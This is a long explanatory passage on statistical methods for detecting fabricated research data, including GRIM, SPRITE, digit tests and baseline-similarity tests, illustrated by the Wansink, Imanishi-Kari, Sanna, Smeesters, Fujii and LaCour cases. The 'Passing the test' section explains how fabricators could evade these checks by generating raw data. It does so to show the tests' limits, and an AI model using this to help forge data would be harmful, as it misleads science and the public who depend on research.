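These tools became widely known when they were applied to the work of Brian Wansink, who ran the Food and Brand Lab at Cornell University and had helped shape US dietary guidelines. In late 2016 he wrote a blog post praising a student who had got several papers out of a study that had failed to support its original hypothesis. Three early-career researchers, Tim van der Zee, Jordan Anaya and Nick Brown, thought the post described bad statistical practice and started reading the papers.

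Four papers described diners at an all-you-can-eat Italian buffet who had paid either $4 or $8. One table reported average ratings of 2.25 and 3.92 for a group of ten people. The mean of ten whole-number ratings must have 0 as its second decimal, so a reader can see without a calculator that both figures are impossible. The group sizes in the same table added up to 89, although the paper reported 95 diners. The degrees of freedom of its tests, which depend on the number of participants, implied 87 or 86. All four papers seemed to describe the same diners, but two analyzed 122 people, another 105 and the last 95.

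Van der Zee and colleagues listed about 150 such problems. Statcheck found none of them because it could not read most of the test results. The researchers caught many wrong results by recalculating the tests from the printed means and standard deviations. To allow for rounding, they worked out the highest and lowest test results that the printed figures could give. In one case the range was 13.41 to 14.04, but the paper reported 15.42. Van der Zee told the newspaper Mare, in *Statistics reflux*, that most of the errors were not so bad on their own but that the quantity was worrying.

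When the critics asked for the data, the lab's communications specialist suggested that they run the study again. The lab released the data later, as press attention grew. *Statistical infarction* (Anaya et al., 2017) reported no evidence of fabrication in them, though many responses were missing, unusual or logically impossible. Yet the critics knew of no other case with so many impossible means and standard deviations for its size. Their best guess was that the lab had split one project into several papers and mixed up the pieces.

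By then they had found problems in at least 45 of the lab's publications. GRIM did not work on some of these because the groups were too large or the means had only one decimal place. *Recovering data from summary statistics* (Heathers, Anaya and colleagues, 2018) describes a program, SPRITE, that can still test such papers. It needs the mean, the standard deviation, the number of people, and the lowest and highest possible scores. It starts with random scores that have the right mean. It then picks two scores, raises one and lowers the other by the same amount, which changes the spread but not the mean, and repeats this until the standard deviation is right. The result is one data set that could have produced the published figures, and further runs give others. Failing to find a data set with SPRITE does not quite prove that none exists, but a slower program, CORVIDS, can settle the question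 by finding every possible data set.

In one of Wansink's papers, 45 schoolchildren took an average of 19.4 carrots each at lunch, with a standard deviation of 19.9. SPRITE found no solution unless at least one child took 41 carrots or more. If 41 was the maximum, nearly every child must have taken either 41 carrots or none. A more natural spread required some children to take even more. The lab then published a long correction explaining that these were "matchstick carrots", each a quarter of a carrot, which made the totals believable. The correction also changed every mean in the table, and the children turned out to be preschoolers. The journal eventually retracted the paper over how it described its funding.

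Simple arithmetic showed that two figures in another paper could not both be right. The paper reported that 401 men gave steak or beef an average score of 3.2 out of 5 as a comfort food, and that 77% of them scored it 4 or 5. Even if the 77% had all chosen 4 and everyone else had chosen 1, the average would have been about 3.3.

Cornell's first review, in 2017, concluded that the errors in the buffet papers did not amount to misconduct. In September 2018, the medical journal JAMA retracted six of Wansink's studies. According to KQED, Cornell had told the editors that Wansink had not kept the original data and that the university could not vouch for the results. WSKG's *Cornell Finds Laboratory Head Falsified Data* (2018) reports that a faculty committee found by a preponderance of the evidence that Wansink had falsified data. Wansink announced his retirement. In a statement in Retraction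 Watch's *Wansink admits mistakes, but says there was "no fraud, no intentional misreporting"* (2018), he admitted to typing errors and to giving the wrong ages for preschool children in two papers.

Cornell refused to publish the committee's full report, citing the anonymity of the people it had interviewed. Brown's *A coda to the Wansink story* (2023) quotes the university's provost as saying that Cornell does not release such reports. A second inquiry covered only papers connected to federal funding, which left out many that critics had questioned. GRIM and the other checks led people to examine Wansink's work, but without the full report, the public does not know which data the committee judged to be false, or whether any of the impossible means came from them.

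### False alarms and missed errors

A correct mean can fail the GRIM test if the reader has the wrong number of responses. If one of the 28 students in the pigs experiment had skipped the question, the mean would come from 27 ratings, and 140/27 is 5.185, which rounds to 5.19. A paper that mentioned only the 28 participants would then fail the test. The group sizes may also be unknown. The guide to scrutiny discusses a study of 40 people with group means of 5.3 and 4.71. If the groups had 20 people each, 4.71 is impossible, but both means are possible with groups of 23 and 17.

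Rounding also complicates the test. If 16 people's scores add up to 114, the mean is exactly 7.125. Most people would round this up to 7.13, but some software rounds a final 5 to the nearest even digit and prints 7.12. Brown and Heathers accept both. Some authors also drop a final zero, so 3.4 may mean 3.40. For 16 people, a mean of 3.4 is possible if the author rounded to one decimal place, since 54/16 is 3.375. It is impossible if the author meant 3.40, because the nearest possible values are 3.38 and 3.44.

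*Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience*, a commentary from July 2026, collects examples of critics who overlooked such conditions. Some applied GRIM to ages, which researchers may have calculated from dates of birth and recorded with decimals. In a dispute over experiments on whether men can smell women's sexual arousal, a critic treated each man's score as one whole-number rating, and several means looked impossible. The researchers replied that each score averaged two or three ratings, so the right number to divide by was two or three times the number of men. With that correction, some of the means became possible.

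The commentary also includes a trial with 40 cancer patients in each group that reported mean self-esteem scores of 5.67 and 5.77. The nearest totals, 227 and 231, give exactly 5.675 and 5.775. Both printed means are wrong under ordinary rounding, and the commentary classes them as borderline failures. They would pass under Brown and Heathers's more generous rule, even though the journal later retracted the trial after concerns about its data and p-values. But a strict rule would produce false alarms whenever a careful author's software rounded the other way. The commentary recommends stating the conditions with the result, for example by writing that a mean is impossible if the scores were whole numbers and the group size is correct.

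GRIM also misses some errors. Van der Zee and colleagues note that if 58 people have a mean of 4.28, the test catches a reported mean of 4.27 but passes one of 4.26.

### Passing the test

A fabricator can avoid all of these failures by inventing the raw data first and calculating the statistics from them by computer. Twenty-eight invented ratings add up to a whole number just as real ones do, so their mean will pass GRIM. The standard deviation will pass GRIMMER, and the p-value will pass statcheck. SPRITE can still expose invented scores that are oddly distributed, but not scores with a believable spread.

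The same is true of someone who alters real data. If the experimenter in the tea study changes person A's score from 8 to 18, the tea group's total becomes 58 and its mean 14.50, which is a possible mean for four people. If the experimenter instead deletes person A, the mean becomes 40/3, or 13.33, which is possible for three people but not for four. GRIM can therefore catch an experimenter who hides the deletion by still reporting four tea drinkers, but not one who reports three.

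GRIM is most likely to catch people who fabricate data the easiest way, by typing false means straight into a paper. Even they can evade it by checking each mean before submitting and changing, for example, 5.19 to 5.18. But nobody can do this for a paper already in print. The articles in Brown and Heathers's survey had all appeared by the end of 2015, before the test was published, so their authors had no reason to prepare for it. A new test can therefore catch past fabricators who guarded only against the checks that existed when they wrote.

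A fabricator starting today would be safest producing a full set of raw data, perhaps with software, which means inventing 28 separate ratings that look as if 28 different people gave them.

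## Numbers that are too regular: digits and chance variation

Inventing 28 separate ratings is hard mainly because people have a poor idea of what chance looks like. According to *Just post it* (Simonsohn, 2012), people who imagine four tosses of a coin almost never imagine four heads or four tails. Real coins land that way 2 times in 16, or 12.5% of the time. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called this mistake a belief in the law of small numbers, meaning that people expect even a tiny sample to resemble the population it comes from. Many people would also suspect a coin that gave at least four identical results in a row in 20 tosses, but a fair coin has a 77% chance of doing so.

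A fabricator who shares this belief tends to leave out the runs, clumps and lopsided groups that real samples contain. Some tests check for these omissions in the digits of the numbers, and others in how much groups of people differ.

### First digits

In many large collections of numbers, such as the populations of towns, about 30% of the entries begin with a 1 and fewer than 5% begin with a 9. This regularity is Benford's law, after the physicist Frank Benford, who described it in 1938. The expected share of numbers with first digit d is:

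P(d) = log10(1 + 1/d)

| First digit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected share | 30.1% | 17.6% | 12.5% | 9.7% | 7.9% | 6.7% | 5.8% | 5.1% | 4.6% |

A growing town is an example of how the pattern arises. At 2% a year, a town of 1,000 people takes 35 years to reach 2,000, and its population begins with a 1 all that time. Growing from 9,000 to 10,000 takes only about five years, and then another long stretch of 1s begins. More generally, if the logarithms of the numbers are spread evenly over several powers of ten, the share of numbers that begin with d is log10(d + 1) − log10(d), which equals the formula above.

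The law therefore needs numbers that vary enormously in size, and Hartgerink requires a range from 1 to at least a million. The scale must also have a true zero and no cutoff at either end, and people must not have rounded the numbers to ones they like. Adult heights in centimeters nearly all begin with 1, and the scores in the tea experiment cannot exceed 20, so genuine data of either kind would fail the test. Accountants can use the law to look for invented payments because payments may range from a few dollars to millions, but few measurements in the social sciences meet the conditions.

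Even where Benford's law holds, fabricators may follow it without trying. Hartgerink cites two studies as evidence. Andreas Diekmann (2007) asked students to invent regression coefficients, which express how much one quantity changes when another does. The first digits they invented became rarer from 1 to 9, much as real ones do, but the later digits fitted the expected pattern less well. Diekmann concluded that anyone checking such figures for fabrication should pay more attention to the later digits. Bruce Burns (2009) had people estimate quantities they did not know, and the first digits of their estimates also came fairly close to the law.

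### Last digits

Suppose a trial reports the weights of 100 patients to a tenth of a kilogram. The first digit of each weight depends on the patient's size, but the last is practically a matter of luck. Each digit from 0 to 9 should therefore end about ten of the weights. A fabricator who types the weights from imagination may avoid 0 and 5, which look too round, and use 3 and 7 too often. The counts might be:

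| Last digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Times it occurs | 4 | 9 | 11 | 16 | 9 | 5 | 10 | 18 | 12 | 6 |
| (Count − 10)² / 10 | 3.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 3.6 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 0 | 6.4 | 0.4 | 1.6 |

The bottom row shows the squared difference between each digit's count and the expected count, divided by the expected count. These values add up to the chi-square statistic, here 18.4. If all ten digits were equally likely, about 3 in 100 honest trials would give a sum at least this large, so this is weak evidence. But the same proportions in 500 weights would give a chi-square of 92, which would occur by chance less than once in a trillion trials.

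Hartgerink puts the minimum for a meaningful test at about 50 numbers. The numbers also need enough digits. When he drew 100,000 values from a bell curve centered on zero, the frequencies were clearly uneven for the first and second digits and nearly equal from the third digit onward.

Honest people can also produce uneven last digits. A nurse who reads a dial to the nearest kilogram and writes 71.0 will fill the file with zeros. In other cases genuine digits should be uneven, and an even spread looks wrong. Dirk Smeesters, a social psychologist at Erasmus University Rotterdam, ran a study in which people stated the most they would pay for each of two T-shirts. People usually answer such questions in round numbers. In various studies by other researchers, and in one that Simonsohn ran with the same shirts, multiples of five made up much more than the 20% that random answers would produce.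 In Smeesters's data they made up about 20%.

Digit tests therefore depend on knowing how real people would have recorded the numbers. When Hartgerink later paid people to invent raw data, digit tests did no better than guessing at identifying the fabricated data.

### The Imanishi-Kari case

The last-digit test grew out of one of the longest misconduct disputes in American science. In 1986 the immunologist Thereza Imanishi-Kari, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), published a paper in *Cell* with the Nobel laureate David Baltimore and four others. They reported that inserting a foreign antibody gene into mice changed the antibodies the mice made from their own genes. Margot O'Toole, a researcher in Imanishi-Kari's laboratory, then found 17 notebook pages that seemed to contradict the paper.

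Reviewers at Tufts University, MIT and the National Institutes of Health found errors but no misconduct. A congressional subcommittee had the Secret Service examine the notebooks, and in October 1994 the Office of Research Integrity found that Imanishi-Kari had fabricated data. It proposed barring her from federal grants for ten years.

The statistical case concerned numbers she had written by hand. In her experiments, a machine called a gamma counter measured the radioactivity of each sample and printed the count on a paper tape. For part of one set, known as the June subcloning data, the notebook held handwritten counts and no tape. Most of these counts ended in zero because she had rounded them, so the usual last-digit test was useless. James Mosimann, the office's statistician, instead used the last nonzero digit of each count, unless it was also the first digit, so 38,200 gave a 2 and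 800 was left out. He expected each digit from 1 to 9 to appear one time in nine. For comparison, he used a computer to round undisputed counts, most of them from tapes.

*A Case of Scientific Fraud?* (Bohossian, 2006) reports that 14 of 15 comparison sets had digits even enough to pass at the 5% level, but only one of 16 sets of questioned handwritten digits did. The comparison set that failed had a p-value of 0.005, which is less remarkable among 15 tests. In the June data, the digits 1, 3, 7 and 8 appeared too often among the low counts, and the p-value for those 260 digits was below 0.0001. The 16 results for the questioned digits were not independent, because some of the sets were parts of larger ones.

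Imanishi-Kari appealed to the Department of Health and Human Services' Departmental Appeals Board, and a three-member panel heard the case over six weeks in 1995. The panel found that the office had not shown misconduct to be more likely than not on any of its charges (*Thereza Imanishi-Kari, Ph.D., DAB No. 1582*, 1996).

Both sides could accept that a person had influenced the digits, but they disagreed about whether that person had invented numbers or copied a tape loosely. The panel pointed out that Imanishi-Kari had no reason to copy exactly, since only the relative size of the counts mattered to her. The print on the tapes was sometimes hard to read, and other researchers in the laboratory also wrote down approximate values. Rounding counts by eye can favor certain digits, just as inventing numbers does.

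The panel also doubted that the comparison was fair. Where Imanishi-Kari's rounding could be checked against the tapes, she had turned 19,890 into 19,000 and 4,433 into 4,000, while Mosimann's rule would have given 20,000 and 4,400. The office could partly answer this objection, because in one set of tape counts the digits occurred about equally often whether she or the computer had done the rounding, with p-values of 0.82 and 0.79. But this set supplied only about 50 digits, and it could not show how carefully she had copied other tapes. Even frequencies are a reasonable expectation for the final digit of a number, but the office had not shown that they should also be expected for the digits Mosimann had selected.

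Another of Mosimann's tests examined the spread of the counts. Repeated readings of a single radioactive source follow the Poisson distribution, in which the standard deviation is the square root of the mean. Readings of a source that averages 400 counts a minute typically vary by about 20. The disputed counts came from many different samples, so Mosimann allowed for a mixture of up to nine Poisson distributions, the most his computer could handle. Terence Speed, a Berkeley statistician who testified for Imanishi-Kari without payment, said that there was no compelling scientific reason for such counts to follow the model. When Speed grouped the counts in steps of 30 instead of 10, one of the questioned sets fitted the model. The panel was reluctant to infer fabrication from a result that another reasonable analysis could reverse.

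The content of the pages also counted in her favor. The biologist Walter Gilbert, a witness for the office, testified that people who fake experiments generally produce data that are too accurate. But many of the disputed pages contained conflicting or bizarre results that were more likely to raise questions than to settle them, and none of the data sets in the statistical analyses had appeared in the *Cell* paper. This argument is weaker against Haldane's second-order faker, who would add some untidiness on purpose. The panel considered that possibility but saw no reason why such a faker would invent results strange enough to attract attention.

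The panel did not reject statistical evidence of fabrication in general. The Office of Research Integrity's second statistician, Dr. Barron of American University, had testified that he would not infer fabrication from the numbers alone and would treat them as support only if the other evidence was compelling. According to the office's *ORI Newsletter* (1996), the decision rested largely on the panel's rejection of the Secret Service testimony. Without that testimony, there was no other evidence for the uneven digits to support.

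### Standard deviations that match too closely

Two groups drawn from the same population will have slightly different means. Their standard deviations should differ too, which is easier to forget. For a group of n people, the standard deviation typically differs from the population's by about SD / √(2n), which is about 4.6 for 15 people and a standard deviation of 25.

Simonsohn, of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, noticed a violation in a 2011 paper by the psychologist Lawrence Sanna and colleagues. They had predicted that people would behave more kindly when they were physically higher up. In one experiment, participants went up to a theater stage, went down to the orchestra pit or stayed where they were, and then poured hot sauce for somebody else to eat.

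| Group (15 people each) | Mean amount of sauce | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | 39.74 | 25.09 |
| Orchestra pit | 85.74 | 24.58 |
| Neither | 65.73 | 25.65 |

The people in the pit poured more than twice as much as those on the stage, but the standard deviations of these two groups differ by only 2%. To find out how unusual this was, Simonsohn had a computer draw three groups of 15 from bell curves with the reported means and a shared standard deviation of 25.11. It then calculated the standard deviation of each group, measured how far apart the three results were, and repeated the procedure 100,000 times. The spread of the three published figures, itself expressed as a standard deviation, is 0.54. Only 1.3% of the simulated experiments had a spread that small. (Hartgerink's thesis gives 1.21%, and attributes the figures to Smeesters by mistake.)

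A formula gives nearly the same answer without a computer. If three numbers come from one bell curve with standard deviation σ, the chance that their own standard deviation is s or less is 1 − exp(−s²/σ²). Here s is 0.54 and σ is the typical miss of 4.58, so the chance is about 1.4%.

An honest researcher would get such a result about once in 75 experiments, so it proves little. But the paper contained two more experiments with the same peculiarity, and only 15 of 100,000 simulated papers showed it as strongly in all three. Simonsohn had chosen the test after noticing the pattern, which makes any p-value overstate the evidence, so he checked other papers by Sanna. In one from 2003, the chance of such similar standard deviations was below 1 in 58 billion.

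If the three groups had different true standard deviations, the case would be stronger, because their sample standard deviations should then have differed more than those in the simulation. Simonsohn also checked whether hot sauce and the other measures naturally produce similar standard deviations. He collected results from other researchers who had used comparable measures, and the standard deviations in those results varied far more.

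Sanna and his colleagues supplied the raw data, which ruled out a printing error and revealed another oddity. In one experiment, the gap between the highest and lowest score was 10 in all three groups. The gaps were 76, 76 and 74 in the second experiment, and 28, 26 and 28 in the third. The highest and lowest scores in small groups normally vary a great deal. Someone could produce such data by inventing one group of scores, copying it, and adding a different constant to each copy, since adding a constant changes neither the range nor the standard deviation. The published figures are not enough to tell whether anyone did this.

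### Means that match too closely

Smeesters's data had a different fault, which was that groups predicted to score alike had averages that were too similar. He and a junior colleague gave 169 people instructions in a red, blue or white folder and asked them to write about a model, a professor, Kate Moss or Albert Einstein. The participants then answered 20 general knowledge questions. The theory predicted high scores in six of the twelve groups and low scores in the other six. The low groups averaged 9.07, 9.43, 9.43, 9.56, 9.64 and 9.78, and the high groups averaged between 11.43 and 12.07.

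Most groups had 14 people and a standard deviation near 2.8, so by chance the group means should vary with a standard deviation of about 0.75. The standard deviation was only 0.24 among the six low means and 0.23 among the six high means. When Simonsohn simulated the experiment with one true mean for all the low groups and another for all the high groups, only 21 of 100,000 runs produced means as similar. Real groups would probably have had slightly different true means, which would have made the published result even less likely.

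The individual scores were also too evenly spread. One group's scores were 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9, 9, 10, 10, 10, 12, 12, 14 and 15, and no score appeared more than three times in any group. Simonsohn randomly reassigned the scores to the groups 100,000 times, and only 93 of the reassignments had so little repetition. The law of small numbers would lead someone to invent scores like these, because four or five people in a real group often get the same score, and an inventor would find that suspicious.

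Smeesters told the university's committee that he might have graded two questions wrongly, and that people who knew the answer to one hard question might always have known the answer to another. But wrong grading adds noise, and linked answers would have given more people the same score. Either would have produced the opposite of what Simonsohn found. Smeesters also said that he had dropped participants who failed an attention check. Removing careless answers reduces the standard deviation within groups, so the differences between their means should have looked larger by comparison. Akst's *Another Victim of Suspicious Data* reports that an investigation found evidence of misconduct in two of his papers and that he resigned. Sanna also resigned.

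Simonsohn suspected an author only if the pattern appeared in several of that author's papers and was absent from similar work by others. He also contacted authors privately and gave them time to reply. In a third case he was almost certain of fraud but could not get the raw data, so the suspicion remained unresolved.

The same reasoning applies to other kinds of regularity. Error Statistics' *Who ya gonna call for statistical Fraudbusting?* (2014) reproduces a complaint about three papers by Jens Förster, a psychologist at the University of Amsterdam. The papers covered 40 experiments and 2,284 participants. Many of the experiments compared low, middle and high conditions, and the middle mean repeatedly fell almost exactly halfway between the other two. According to the complaint, the chance of results this consistently linear was about 1 in 5 × 10²⁰. Förster denied manipulating data.

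A probability that small rules out chance, but it applies only if the researchers sampled and reported everything honestly and in full. That assumption may be false for some reason other than fabrication.

### Mendel's peas

The best-known dispute over results that fit a theory too well concerns Gregor Mendel, whose experiments with pea plants founded genetics. His theory predicted that a quarter of certain peas would be wrinkled, or about 1,831 of 7,324. He reported 1,850, a difference of 19, when chance would typically cause one of about 37. He also reported 2,001 green peas out of 8,023, where the theory predicted 2,006.

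Either result could easily be honest, but the statistician Ronald Fisher objected that nearly all the results were this close to theory. *Fake Data* (Simonsohn, 2014) gives Fisher's 1936 estimate that genuine experiments would agree so well with theory only 7 times in 100,000, which is about as damning as the 21 in 100,000 for Smeesters.

Fisher also found that some of Mendel's results matched a ratio that was wrong for the test he used. Mendel's theory predicted that one-third of the plants showing a dominant trait were pure. To check this, he grew ten offspring from each plant and classed the parent as pure if all ten had the trait. But a hybrid passes this test by chance 5.6% of the time (0.75¹⁰), so about 37% of the plants should have seemed pure, or 223 out of 600. Mendel reported 201, almost exactly one-third.

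Fisher suspected that an assistant who knew what Mendel expected had doctored the counts. Milder explanations are possible. Mendel may have thrown out a few odd plants, or repeated an experiment that came out badly and reported only the second attempt. Someone who could not decide whether a pea was wrinkled may have leaned toward the answer Mendel expected. All of these would bias the counts, and some would be considered falsification today, but the counts would still come from real peas.

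Simonsohn argues that this defense works for Mendel but not for the psychologists, because Mendel had something to gain from regular data. His theory predicted exact proportions, so selecting favorable results would have pulled the data toward them. Smeesters only needed the high groups to score higher than the low ones. Discarding inconvenient participants would have pushed the two sets of groups apart without making the six low groups resemble one another. So a motive for tidy data makes fabrication less certain, because an honest but biased scientist could also have produced such data.

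### Trial groups that are too alike

Medical trials offer many chances to test for excessive similarity. In a randomized trial, chance decides which patients receive the treatment. The published paper usually includes a baseline table, which lists the patients' ages, weights and other characteristics before treatment. Any difference between the groups at that stage is due to chance, so its likely size can be predicted.

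Take two groups of 50 patients whose ages have a standard deviation of 10 years. Their mean ages will typically differ by about two years. If they differ by only 0.1 year, the p-value is 0.96, meaning that 96% of honest trials would show a bigger gap. One such result can occur by chance, but baseline p-values from honest trials should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about one in ten should fall between 0.9 and 1. A fabricator who believes that random assignment makes groups practically equal will produce far too many p-values in that range.

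A simple way to combine the evidence is what Hartgerink calls the reversed Fisher method. For k independent p-values it calculates:

χ² = −2 × [ln(1 − p₁) + ln(1 − p₂) + … + ln(1 − pₖ)]

and compares the result with the chi-square distribution with 2k degrees of freedom. Three baseline p-values of 0.95, 0.97 and 0.99 give 22.2. Genuine groups would be this similar about once in 900 trials.

John Carlisle, an anesthetist at Torbay Hospital in England, applied a related method to the work of Yoshitaka Fujii, a Japanese anesthesiologist who had published a great many trials, often of drugs against nausea after surgery. In 2000, Peter Kranke and two colleagues had already written to the journal *Anesthesia & Analgesia* that Fujii's results were "incredibly nice", because side effects such as headache occurred at suspiciously similar rates in different groups. The journal printed the letter with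 a reply from Fujii, and he continued to publish trials for another decade.

In 2012 Carlisle reported an analysis of 168 of Fujii's trials, published between 1991 and 2011. He collected the means, standard deviations and rates for 33 variables and compared their distributions with those that chance would produce. The distributions of 28 variables did not match, and the probability of their arising by chance ranged from 1 in 25 to less than 1 in 10³³.

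Such tiny figures depend on some assumptions that do not hold in real trials, including that the variables are independent. If chance puts taller patients in one group, that group will probably be heavier too, so the differences in height and weight are partly the same coincidence. Suppose a paper lists weight in kilograms, weight in pounds and a third figure calculated from them, each with a p-value of 0.95. The formula treats them as three separate pieces of evidence and gives a probability of 0.6%, although the true figure is 5%.

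Rounding can also make honest groups look identical. If two groups of 30 patients have mean ages of 42.6 and 43.4, with a standard deviation of 10, the p-value is about 0.76. If a paper rounds both means to 43, the p-value appears to be exactly 1, and the formula then breaks down because the logarithm of zero is infinite. Some trials also balance the groups deliberately, for example by giving each the same number of women, so their groups should be more alike at baseline than a coin toss would make them.

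Carlisle and Dexter, in *Calculating the probability of random sampling for continuous variables*, found that the 2012 method was inaccurate when papers rounded their means too coarsely, and they corrected for this by simulating trials on a computer. Among 158 of Fujii's trials, the number with a probability below 1 in 100,000 fell from 24 to 12. That is still far more than chance would produce, and Carlisle and Dexter confirmed that Fujii's results were extremely unlikely to have come from real observations. His results also differed sharply from those of 329 trials by other researchers.

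Fujii lost his job for another reason: The Scientist's *The Retraction Mother Lode* reports that Toho University in Tokyo fired him for publishing studies without an ethics committee's approval. The editors of 23 journals then asked seven institutions that had employed him to check his original data and confirm that the studies had taken place. Investigators from the Japanese Society of Anesthesiologists marked 183 papers for retraction, and many accounts give that figure as his total. According to Retraction Watch's *The new retraction record holder is a German anesthesiologist, with 184* (2023), journals had retracted only 172.

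The delay between the letter of 2000 and the investigation of 2012 was not due to a lack of evidence. Kranke and his colleagues had already found the right kind of anomaly and published it where Fujii's editors would read it. Carlisle analysed far more trials and calculated a probability for each variable, which made the pattern harder to dismiss as coincidence.

Carlisle later applied the method to trials by researchers nobody had accused. Retraction Watch (2017) describes his survey of eight journals, six of them in anesthesiology. He flagged trials whose baseline figures were so similar or so different that they would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 trials. About two in 100 trials met this criterion, some 200 times as many as expected by chance.

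Errors in running or reporting a trial can also produce suspicious numbers. PREDIMED, a Spanish trial of the Mediterranean diet published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, came under scrutiny, and its investigators discovered that one site had assigned whole clinics to the same diet instead of assigning patients individually. The journal retracted the paper in 2018 and published a corrected version. Mislabeling standard errors as standard deviations can raise the same suspicion. A standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the group's size, so in a group of 100 it is a tenth as large, and the mislabeling makes ordinary differences between groups look impossibly large.

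Between February 2017 and March 2020, Carlisle also checked 526 unpublished trials submitted to the journal *Anaesthesia*. He found false data in 67 (44%) of the 153 trials for which he had individual patients' data, but in only 6 (2%) of the 373 for which he did not. The gap may partly reflect which authors the journal had asked for their data. But unless those requests had singled out nearly all of the trials with false data, many of the 373 probably contained false data that did not show in their summary tables.

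## Missing relationships, copied records and borrowed data

Carlisle found far more false data when he had individual patients' records, and one reason is that full records show how the columns are related. Tall patients tend to be heavier, and someone with high blood pressure in the morning usually has it in the afternoon too. These relationships arise naturally in genuine data because all the numbers in a row come from the same patient.

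Invented data contain relationships between variables only if the fabricator puts them there. A questionnaire with 20 answers has 190 pairs (20 × 19 / 2), and a paper may discuss only three or four of them. The fabricator will take care over those and may never think about the rest, such as the link between sleep and recall in the tea experiment.

It is safest to look for such relationships within each group. Suppose a fabricator gives every participant two ratings, one for how enjoyable a task was and one for how interesting. Both ratings are random numbers, from 60 to 80 in the treatment group and from 20 to 40 in the control group. Across all participants the two ratings have a correlation of about 0.92, because the treatment group is high on both. Inside either group the correlation is about zero, which would be very odd for real people. A genuine relationship still appears within the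 groups. In the tea experiment, the correlation between sleep and recall is 0.85 after subtracting each group's average.

A fabricator who copies genuine rows preserves all these relationships, even the unnoticed ones, but somebody may find the original.

### LaCour's voters

In December 2014 *Science* published a paper by Michael LaCour, a graduate student in Los Angeles, and the political scientist Donald Green. It reported that a 20-minute conversation with a gay canvasser made voters much warmer toward gay people, and that the change lasted more than a year. The data supposedly came from a series of surveys of 11,948 voters in Los Angeles County. One question was a "feeling thermometer", on which they rated their feelings toward gay men and lesbians from 0 to 100.

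David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, two other political scientists, admired the study and wanted to extend it. According to the timeline in *Irregularities in LaCour (2014)* (Broockman, Kalla and Aronow, 2015), Broockman and Kalla were planning the extension early in 2015 when they noticed that the voters' answers were more stable than in any other repeated survey they had seen, and that surprisingly many voters had agreed to take part. They set these doubts aside. On May 6 they began a pilot study, and far fewer people responded than LaCour had reported.

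On May 15, they called the survey firm they believed had recruited LaCour's voters, hoping to learn how he had done so well, and asked for the employee who had helped him. The firm said it did not know the project, had never employed anyone of that name and could not have done much of what the paper described. They went back to the data the same day. Four days later they published their report with Peter Aronow of Yale, and Green asked *Science* to retract the paper. Months of private doubts about the numbers had led nowhere, but extending the study required practical details, which turned out to be false.

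The first survey looked realistic because many people had answered exactly 50, as they do on real feeling thermometers. Broockman therefore suspected that the answers came from someone else's real survey. A likely source was the 2012 Cooperative Campaign Analysis Project (CCAP), a national survey, because the paper had used its question wording and reported a result from its data. That data set was not generally available, but Kalla found a copy that another researcher had posted with an unrelated article.

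The investigators compared the two sets of answers using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. For each rating from 0 to 100, the test compares the share of people in each data set who gave that rating or a lower one. The largest gap between the two shares is called D. For LaCour's voters and CCAP, D was 0.009, which is less than one percentage point. Two random samples from the same population would differ at least this much about half the time (p = 0.48).

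Such a match would mean little if everybody's answers to this question looked alike, so Broockman and colleagues collected several sets of reference data, meaning data on the same question that were believed to be genuine.

| Survey compared with LaCour's first survey | Largest gap (D) |
|---|---|
| CCAP, whole country | 0.009 |
| CCAP, Californians only | 0.06 |
| Miami, 2015 | 0.17 or 0.25 |
| Philadelphia, 2015 | 0.21 or 0.28 |
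| American National Election Study, 2000, 2002 and 2004 | 0.25 to 0.28 |

The Miami and Philadelphia figures depend on how one treats people who did not answer. LaCour's voters supposedly all lived in Los Angeles County, but they resembled the full sample of a national survey more closely than they resembled its Californian respondents. His two experiments also matched each other almost perfectly, although he said he had recruited the voters in different parts of the county and let them bring in friends and relatives.

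The later surveys looked much less real. Feeling thermometers are unreliable, and a person who answers 70 today may answer 60 next month without having changed their mind. In LaCour's second experiment, the later answers of voters whom no canvasser had approached correlated at 0.96 to 0.97 with their first answers. None of those 3,160 later answers fell far outside a bell curve centered on the voter's first answer, although in a real survey somebody would have misread the question or clicked in the wrong place.

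The share of uncanvassed voters who answered exactly 50 also fell, from 19% (231 of 1,203) in the first survey to 3% (34 of 1,039) in the second, while the number who answered exactly 0 rose from 1 to 38. Adding a random number to each first answer would produce both changes. It would scatter the answers at 50 and push some of the lowest answers below zero, and the fabricator would have to reset those to 0.

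One possible innocent explanation was that the surveys changed format after the first one. In that case, the later surveys should have had something in common that the first one lacked. But if each later survey was just the first one plus its own random noise, the correlation between two later surveys should equal the product of their correlations with the first. For the second and third surveys, that product is 0.972 × 0.959, or 0.932, and the actual correlation was 0.931. Whatever changed a voter's answer between the first and second surveys left no trace in the third, as a real change of opinion or a change of format should have done.

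Voters who open the door to canvassers usually differ somewhat in their attitudes from those who don't, though not in every study. This relationship was also missing from LaCour's data, where the two groups started out with nearly the same attitudes.

"No one of the irregularities we report alone constitutes definitive evidence," Broockman and colleagues wrote. An early draft of the paper, for instance, had mentioned that in the first experiment the second survey displayed each voter's previous answer, which could explain why those answers hardly changed. The investigators ruled out the possibility that LaCour had posted the wrong file by reproducing one of the paper's main results exactly from it. They were persuaded because the irregularities had accumulated and one simple procedure could explain them. They took the CCAP answers, added random noise from a bell curve with a standard deviation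 of 8.4, rounded the results and cut them off at 0 and 100. The outcome was statistically indistinguishable from LaCour's third survey.

*Science* retracted the paper on May 28 with Green's agreement but without LaCour's. Its editor gave mostly non-statistical reasons in McNutt (2015), *Editorial retraction*. LaCour's lawyer had confirmed that LaCour never made the payments to participants that the paper described, and that the paper's funding statement was untrue. McNutt also mentioned the statistical irregularities and noted that LaCour had not produced the original survey data.

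According to Retraction Watch's *Michael LaCour archives*, Kalla and Broockman later ran a genuine study of 10-minute conversations about the difficulties facing transgender people, and its results suggested that the 2014 finding was correct. So a replication might well have supported LaCour's claim.

### The insurance mileage

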